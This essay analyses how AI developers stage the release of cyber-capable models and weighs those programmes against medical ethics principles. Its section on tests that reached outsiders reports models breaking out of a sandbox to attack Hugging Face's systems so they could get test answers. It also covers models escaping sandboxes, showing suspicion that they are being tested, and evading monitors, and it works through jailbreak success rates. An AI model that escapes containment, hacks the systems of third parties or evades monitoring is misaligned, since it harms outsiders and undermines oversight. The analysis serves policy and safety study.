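Each step was also irreversible. If researchers had discovered serious misuse in June, OpenAI could have withheld the August version but could not have recalled the May one. In 2020 it offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through its own servers, partly so that it could cut off harmful uses.

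### How far a release can be reversed

Developers now choose from a range of options, which run roughly from the most contained to the least.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and automated tests | Stop the test or retrain the model |
| Vetted access | People or organisations the developer has approved | Remove a user, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off |
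| Monitored public access | Almost anyone who signs up | The same, though it may notice misuse late among so many users |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy of the file | Decide not to publish the next model |

A developer can withdraw access to a model at every stage except the last, when its weights can be downloaded. But anyone who has already used the model to write an exploit, which is a working way to break into a system through a flaw, keeps the exploit. Competitors can also train their own models on thousands of its answers, a practice called distillation, and the original developer can't control those models. A thief who copied the weights could make an internal model downloadable overnight.

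Most of the staged releases of 2026 concern cybersecurity. A model that can find a flaw in a program helps maintainers fix it, but also helps attackers use it against the program's users. Developers have mostly tried to give maintainers access first.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

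Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that would get the model first, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, because one repair to their code can protect millions of users. Partners were to use the model for defence, such as searching their own systems and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised a public report within 90 days. It would consider a general release once it could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try the new safeguards on a less capable model first.

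An update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) followed on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days. The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

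The update gave only totals and a few examples, because details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Anthropic promised more details once users had widely installed the repairs. The delay is reasonable, but outsiders cannot yet check most of the 10,000 flaws the partners reported. That figure also counts every flaw found, whether or not it has been fixed.

Anthropic published more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects.

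| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or by Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

(The last two rows include some flaws that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked for reports straight away.)

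About 91% of the flaws that people checked were real, although more than a third of the checked reports were either false or less serious than the model had estimated. Repairs went much more slowly. Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones. Some of the delay was because a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average and many reports were recent. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In August, the company set up a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Developers can use the credits to have the model write repairs as well as find flaws, but somebody still has to check the repairs.

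On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a more explicit test for choosing members, which is whether a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

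There was no open application process yet. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic behind the scenes. About 200 organisations had the most advanced tools at that point, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them.

### One model under two names

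When Anthropic widened the programme on 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released a model of the same class in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had the safeguards. Existing Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards.

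Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, or most topics in biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic also planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of life scientists while keeping the cybersecurity safeguards in place for them.

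Anthropic said that the safeguards had become robust enough over the preceding months. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for a reward had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic wanted to make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch people using them, though it didn't claim they were impossible. To help catch these users, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days.

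The older model took over in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average gives little idea of how often the classifiers interrupted security work with Fable. If 2% of all sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every such session, the overall figure would be only 2%.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched both versions off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details and that officials seemed worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, this method uncovered a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic objected that this did not justify recalling a product used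 by hundreds of millions of people, but it complied and later restored both models.

So a developer can withdraw a hosted model from the whole world in a day, something no hospital could do with a gene therapy.

Anthropic has kept the names Mythos and Fable for later versions and gradually loosened the restrictions on Fable, the public one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% on cybersecurity and about 40% on biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. It also lets business customers use Mythos 5.2 without joining its vetting programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. Anthropic controls their use mainly by limiting what the product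 lets them do.

### From invitation to application

In October Anthropic replaced its invitations with applications to an expanded vetting programme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What members can do | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Respond to attacks, study malicious software, confirm flaws | No default limit |
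| Red Team | Organisations | Carry out authorised break-in tests and develop exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Organisations | Carry out authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and flight controls | Up to 25 |

Applicants must supply more evidence for each higher tier. An individual must show a government identity document and describe the work, and may have to take a live photograph. A company's in-house testing team must show that the company has a security programme, that someone in authority approves every test in advance, and that the team is competent, for instance through professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. The company must also attest that it does background checks. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and on Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team decisions.

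All members must avoid certain activities, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. By default, it also keeps members' usage data so that it can look for misuse.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized tier. A power company outside the US applying for it would therefore have to satisfy a foreign government's reviewers, although Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure don't need this tier. Existing Glasswing members don't need new approval to use current models through it. If 200 organisations had 25 users each, 5,000 people could have access.

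The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons for turning down applicants, which can apply even to organisations doing useful and lawful work. Anthropic may be unable to confirm an applicant's identity, or the applicant's main business may not be defence. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

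### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started with a broader group than Anthropic did. In February 2026, two months before Glasswing, it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which checked individuals' identities automatically and offered more permissive models to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI still forbade members to steal data, make or deploy malicious software, or test systems without permission. It also committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws.

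In April, OpenAI added tiers of access and announced that it would expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with extra training for security work, for the highest tiers. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company was shifting its focus from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

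By August, OpenAI was running a vetted access programme called Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with fewer blocks, for work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security, for people who need to write exploits or test defences by attacking them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* lists identity checks and legal attestations among the conditions, and says individual members would need a physical security key from September.

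Daybreak Red allows far more than Daybreak Blue. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives OpenAI's own results on a set of sensitive requests. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2% for Blue members, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, completed 95%. The important decision for the most dangerous work is therefore who gets into Red. Blue mainly helps people whose ordinary defensive work would otherwise trigger the filters.

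*Request Daybreak Access* states that OpenAI's checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of applicants plan an attack and that vetting stops 90% of those. The expected number of attackers admitted is 0.2 if 200 people apply and 10 if 10,000 apply. A larger programme reaches many more defenders, but it has to rely more on monitoring members after they join.

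### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, its Preparedness Framework, sort them into levels. A model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

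On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, would reach this level. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first model to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to take control of the computer it was running on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

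On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak; paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers got the fuller capabilities, and OpenAI said that Daybreak Blue members would be next. It did not name a measurable result that had to be met before the next stage.

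Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick models into forbidden cyber work, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore adds classifiers, makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky, and runs monitors that can stop a task partway through. It warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

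The monitors partly depend on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this has become less reliable. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when instructed to, but it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

In November OpenAI released a security version, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Daybreak Red customers and said all Red customers would get it later. OpenAI reported that the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them (55%), compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 new flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated highly severe. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) points out that every figure comes from OpenAI's tests.

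News reports differ on what the Linux figure means. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays one account in which the model wrote exploits for 948 flaws, and another in which OpenAI scanned for 948 potential issues and prepared repairs. If the model was reproducing known flaws, the number measures its ability to attack, not how many new flaws defenders have fixed. The Firefox figure is better evidence of public benefit because Mozilla confirmed the severity of the flaws and began releasing fixes.

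### Tests that reached outsiders

Developers use a new model themselves before choosing their first partner. Staff test whether it can break into systems, often with some of its refusals switched off, because refusals would hide what it can do. The tests are supposed to run in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to real targets.

In July 2026 a sandbox at OpenAI failed while GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were taking a test of their ability to write exploits. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that the models, trying to obtain the test's answers, gained access to the internet and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face, which had not agreed to be involved. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, describes this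 as one of a series of unauthorised hacks involving OpenAI's 5.6 models that summer.

OpenAI later said the safeguards on its public products at the time would probably have prevented the incident. If so, ordinary customers were using a safer version than the one that reached Hugging Face. Even a developer that carefully plans who gets a model first can expose outsiders to it before the planned release begins.

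OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and isolated and monitored its systems more strictly. It then built a simulated version of the failed test, with bait that a model could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

Anthropic has run similar tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, using more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier models to express suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The model might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

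The staff who responded to the attack on Hugging Face were also unable to use the leading AI models during the incident, according to Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. He thinks Daybreak Blue fixes this because it lifts many of the blocks on defensive work. But it does so only for organisations that OpenAI has approved, and a company that never expected to be part of an AI test may not have applied.

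## Do the medical principles apply to AI release?

A patient who receives a gene therapy bears most of its risk. With a cyber model, the approved user gets the benefit, but much of the danger falls on whoever is attacked if the model leaks or a rival builds a similar one. So a developer that chooses the first users is also choosing who will be best protected when attackers get a comparable model.

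Savulescu, Jonas and Kimmelman wrote about patients and volunteers. Their arguments apply to companies and computer networks only by analogy, and the analogy works better for some principles than for others.

### Organisations that are already exposed

Savulescu would start with those who have the worst baseline. In cybersecurity, the nearest match is the "trailing-edge organizations" described in *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities that run important systems with old software and too little money for security. Many have escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had other targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites research in which people took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and warns that AI could remove this bottleneck. These organisations' prospects are therefore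 getting worse even if their own systems stay the same.

They have a poor prognosis, but like the frail patients in gene therapy, they are also more likely to be hurt by the treatment. A repair can crash the system it is supposed to protect. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. A hospital with two computer technicians can't test every repair on a spare copy of its network.

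Other people would also bear most of the loss. If a new tool has a 1% chance of shutting down its user's service for a day, the expected loss is 20 customer-days of service for a software company with 2,000 customers (0.01 × 2,000), and 10,000 person-days of water for a water company that supplies a million people. Considering only how little security the water company has to lose would leave out this harm to the people it supplies.

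Having the "least to lose" is a good reason to protect weak organisations early, but not to make them the first to test a raw model. Their software suppliers can take that risk and pass on fixes that already work.

### Consent when everyone is exposed

A company that joins a vetting programme agrees to its terms, but the patients whose records are on a hospital's computers don't. Asking all of them for consent would raise the same problem as asking every villager to consent to a gene drive.

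In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, because some of its effects appear only once people use it. He thinks informed consent is the wrong test for such experiments because nobody can identify everyone who might be affected, each of them would have a veto, and the information they would need may not exist yet. Instead, he derives sixteen conditions from the principles behind the rules of medical research.

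| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions, in brief |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor the experiment and protect privacy; be able and willing to change or stop it; contain the risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine society's resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
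| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people affected; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let the people affected influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Leave vulnerable people out, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it |

Van de Poel doesn't discuss staged release, though *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* has since applied his framework to AI at work. Programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak do fairly well on his conditions for avoiding harm, since they start small, monitor their users and can switch the model off. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop the experiment.

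The programmes do much worse on autonomy. Members of the public can hardly opt out of the risk that someone might attack their bank or water supply. Anthropic briefed the US government about Mythos Preview but effectively decided for itself who would get it. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who was struck by how much everyone relies on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public".

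The releases may still have been justified, because van de Poel regards his conditions as obligations that stronger reasons can override, and offers them as a framework for argument, not a checklist. Speed might be such a reason, since a parliament could easily take longer to approve a model than a competitor takes to match it. But a parliament could avoid voting on each model by deciding in advance what evidence a developer must produce, who reviews it and who pays if outsiders are harmed.

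Calling any of this an experiment also raises a difficulty. *Editors' Overview*, which introduces a collection of papers on the subject, reports the philosopher Kroes's argument that "control" loses its usual meaning when the experiment takes place in society. This clearly applies to AI release, since a developer can control its own model but not what its rivals publish.

### What vetted users can't teach

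Kimmelman would choose the recipients who can answer the researchers' question with the fewest people harmed. Professional security teams are a good choice if the question is how much a model helps defenders. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report, reproduces a post summarising a paper on 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview in April 2026. They disclosed about 120% more flaws compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which couldn't get the model, but only about 40% more compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms.

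The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because those firms are more like the 13. But Anthropic chose who got the model, and the paper counts disclosed flaws rather than prevented attacks. It also found that freelance bug hunters who had worked on the 13 firms' code moved to other companies' software, so firms without access may have benefited a little too.

Vetted users reveal much less about misuse, because vetting is meant to keep out people who would misuse the model. Suppose 1 in 10,000 members of the public would use it for a serious attack, and vetting stops 90% of them. Among 5,000 approved users, the expected number of attackers is about 0.05, so there is roughly a 95% chance of having none. If the developer then opened the model to 100 million people without better safeguards, it should expect 10,000 attackers. A year without attacks by vetted users would have given almost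 no warning of this. The early haemophilia trials similarly provided little evidence about the patients they excluded.

Developers and governments can test for misuse more directly by attempting attacks with the models themselves. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's test on a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took over the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

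The result shows what an attacker might do with a model whose safeguards are off, as AISI's were in this test. Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. The test also can't measure how many people would attempt such an attack, or how many of them would get past the safeguards on a public version. Developers can learn that only by widening access gradually and watching closely, so they have to accept that some of the misuse they detect will already have hurt someone.

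### Companies that choose whom to protect

The Belmont Report warned researchers against offering promising studies only to patients they favour. Anthropic and OpenAI aren't running medical studies, but they decide which organisations get the strongest protection first. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the 13 firms in the Mythos paper, and it may have gained an advantage over its competitors as well as over hackers.

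The companies also have a commercial interest in selective access. Axios observes that it lets them keep hacking tools away from attackers while finding a way to make money from them, as both consider going public. Some analysts quoted in Nolan's article dismissed the limited releases as marketing. The suspicion is understandable, since describing a model as too dangerous for the public can make security departments want to buy it.

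A company can profit from early access and still choose the recipients fairly, just as a drug company can when it runs a trial. But the profit gives outsiders a reason to want the company to publish its selection rules and let someone else hear appeals. Novartis's subsidiary had a third party draw the names for its free doses of Zolgensma. An AI company can't sensibly choose critical defenders by lottery, but it could reserve places for organisations that can't pay and let an independent panel fill them.

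Countries have the same complaint. In June 2026, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* noted that AISI had received access to Mythos and Anthropic had offered it to the EU, but most of the world was excluded. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* predicts that American allies will become more dependent on the United States as a result. A hospital in Kenya may run the same software as one in Ohio and have fewer people to repair it, so its location is a poor reason to protect it later. There may be security reasons for caution about some governments, but they apply much less to sharing finished repairs than to giving direct access to the model.

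### Waiting while competitors catch up

In medicine, delaying a treatment can lead to deaths, as it would have among boys with SCID-X1. But an untested gene therapy in a freezer doesn't become more dangerous while investigators decide who should receive it. If an AI developer holds back a model, other developers keep working, and one of them may publish an equivalent that anyone can download.

The research organisation Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models (those with downloadable weights) had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in overall capability since January. The latest estimate for cyber tasks comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found in October that the leading open model, GLM-5.3, scored about the same as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

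In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cyber gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from narrow tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks with many steps. Because AISI and Epoch use different tests, the October figure doesn't mean the gap has grown since July.

Even these estimates give only a rough idea of when attackers will catch up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In a test that Mediafax describes, OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81% of its objectives and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. But each DeepSeek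 attempt cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model, so an attacker could fail several times with DeepSeek for the price of one attempt with the better model.

Some attackers may not need to wait for an open model. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says most assessments suggest that China already has comparable capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. Attackers could also steal a model or get into someone else's account.

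AI developers therefore cannot wait as long as makes sense for some gene therapies. A gene therapy team that waited six years for late-appearing leukaemias would learn something valuable about its treatment, but an AI developer that spent six months studying its first ten users would use up most or all of its lead and leave organisations outside the group hardly any safer.

### A race to repair 1,000 flaws

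How much a delay helps depends on who can use the model in the meantime. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws and that attackers will have a similar model in 17 weeks. If every organisation can use the new model and fixes 5% of its remaining flaws each week, about 418 flaws (1,000 × 0.95¹⁷) will be left when attackers catch up.

Suppose half the flaws belong to organisations without access, which fix only 1% of theirs each week. After 17 weeks, 500 × 0.95¹⁷ + 500 × 0.99¹⁷ flaws remain, or about 209 + 421 = 630. To get down to 418, defenders would need a delay of about 37 weeks instead of 17. The choice of first users can therefore matter as much as the length of the delay.

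The table applies the same rates to five release policies. It assumes that a small first group owns 200 of the flaws and that active help lets organisations without direct access fix 3% a week.

| Policy | Flaws left when attackers get a similar model |
|---|---|
| Open release | 1,000, because attackers get it on the first day |
| No release | 843 |
| Small first group | 758 |
| Wide vetted access, covering half the flaws | 630 |
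| The same vetted access, with active help for the other half | 507 |

These figures don't show which policy is best, because they treat all flaws as equally dangerous and leave out leaks. They also count a flaw as fixed when its owner repairs it, although users remain exposed until they install the repair. Giving developers a head start can briefly increase the risk to users, because a public fix can reveal the flaw before users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

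### A few users or many

A small first group is easiest to justify when its members write code that everyone else uses. Fifty such companies might be responsible for half of the 1,000 flaws, and the small group would then do as well as the wide one in the table. A developer can also check 50 companies carefully and notice quickly if one of them loses control of its account. The main objection is that everyone else has to trust the developer's choice and wait for the benefits to reach them. An old hospital system whose supplier has gone out of business may never get a repair.

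Wide vetted access reaches more of the organisations that have to defend themselves, but each new member adds another way for the model to leak. Just Security reports that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. In the example, if wide access led to a leak after five weeks, 862 flaws would still be open, slightly more than if the developer had released nothing and attackers had taken the full 17 weeks. Wider access is worthwhile only if the developer can keep the risk of an early leak low.

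### Active help for those who can't use a model

Ee and Kraprayoon think both approaches pay too little attention to what happens after someone gets access. They use "differential access" to mean shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain as large an advantage as possible over attackers. This involves both withholding models from attackers and getting useful tools to defenders who need more help than a password and some free credits.

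They compare the task to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines, and propose roughly this sequence:

1. Governments decide who needs help first, either because an organisation protects many others or because its failure would do great damage. Recovery time matters too, since a well-protected power grid might be back in hours and a damaged water plant in days.
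2. Developers, security companies and operators turn the model into tools that suit a particular workplace. They can test these on a digital copy of a plant's control system before touching the real one.
3. Engineers go to the organisations and help staff put the tools to use.

ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already putting more than $40 million into tools that find and repair flaws in hospital equipment and networks. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the federal government should lead a wider programme because the companies' own efforts are limited in scope.

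In the 1,000-flaw example, active help leaves 507 flaws after 17 weeks. Without it, defenders would need about 10 extra weeks to do as well. Active help also fits the medical principles best, since it directs protection to the organisations with the worst prospects without making them test a raw model.

The weakness of active help is that it takes time. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that training skilled security staff could take years, while the measured lags are only months long. New security products can also bring new flaws into the networks they are meant to protect. Active help would therefore do the most good if governments had the engineers and money in place before the next dangerous model exists.

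### Everyone or nobody

Some security experts and open-source developers would rather give Mythos to everyone, so that every defender could look for flaws. R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that there are better defences than restricting the leading tools. Supporters of open release can point to an experiment by the security company AISLE, in which openly available models detected several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos when given the pieces of code that contained them. The experiment shows that open models can recognise such flaws, but it doesn't show that they could have found them unaided, because much of the work is finding the right lines among millions.

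A stronger example is Hugging Face, which used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, of the organisation SaferAI, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

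Papadatos has the better argument when the model is well ahead of anything attackers already have. Open release gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, but defenders have more work to do before it helps them. Once similar models are freely available, though, withholding another one mostly inconveniences defenders. Developers should still be careful about publishing the weights, because they can't reverse that decision.

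If a developer releases nothing, no customer can misuse the model or lose control of an account, and the developer has time to test it. If every capable developer did the same, the delay might last long enough for even slow organisations to catch up. But one developer can't arrange that alone. Its competitors will probably match its model, and in the example they would find 843 of the 1,000 flaws still open. The developer could do better by using the private model to search important software and reporting the flaws it finds, but maintainers would still have to repair them. The model could also cause harm during the developer's own tests, as OpenAI's did.

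### Biology and other poor fits

The argument for giving defenders a head start holds only if they can use the same capability to remove the danger. Even in cybersecurity, this is only partly true. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes 44 ways AI could affect attack, defence and cyber conflict, and finds no single answer to which side AI will favour. A model that is good at finding flaws helps someone who can repair them, but one that is good at hiding inside a network may help attackers more.

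Biological capabilities fit much less well. Just Security calls the approach behind Glasswing "uniquely effective" for cyber risks, because defenders can use AI to patch flaws almost as readily as attackers can use it to exploit them. Other risks may need a different response. Ee and Kraprayoon are more optimistic about extending the idea. They expect change to outpace institutions in other fields too, including biology, and think a period of restricted access could give those institutions time to adapt.

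Both could be right, because a head start helps only if defenders can finish something before it ends. Suppose a developer gives vaccine researchers a 28-week head start with a model that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The researchers design a vaccine in two weeks but need another 40 to test and manufacture it, so nobody has been vaccinated when attackers get a similar model. Software owners who fixed 5% of their remaining flaws each week would have fixed about 76% of the original flaws in the same 28 weeks. The vaccine might also work against only one virus, and an attacker could choose another.

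Early access could still help biologists improve disease detection or develop treatments, so there is a case for letting some of them use such a model under close supervision. But the value of their research doesn't mean the public will be safe by the time the model becomes widely available. The argument for withholding the most dangerous capabilities from everyone else is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

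It is also unclear how long such withholding would last. AISI warns that its cyber results support no inferences about other capabilities, so the lag of six or seven months for open models may not hold in biology. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the guardrails from open models, which matters for biological as well as cyber capabilities.

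The medical principles may fit persuasion even less well. A company could give a highly persuasive model to election officials months before anyone else, and they might learn to recognise some of its tricks, but they would have no way to fix voters' susceptibility to them.
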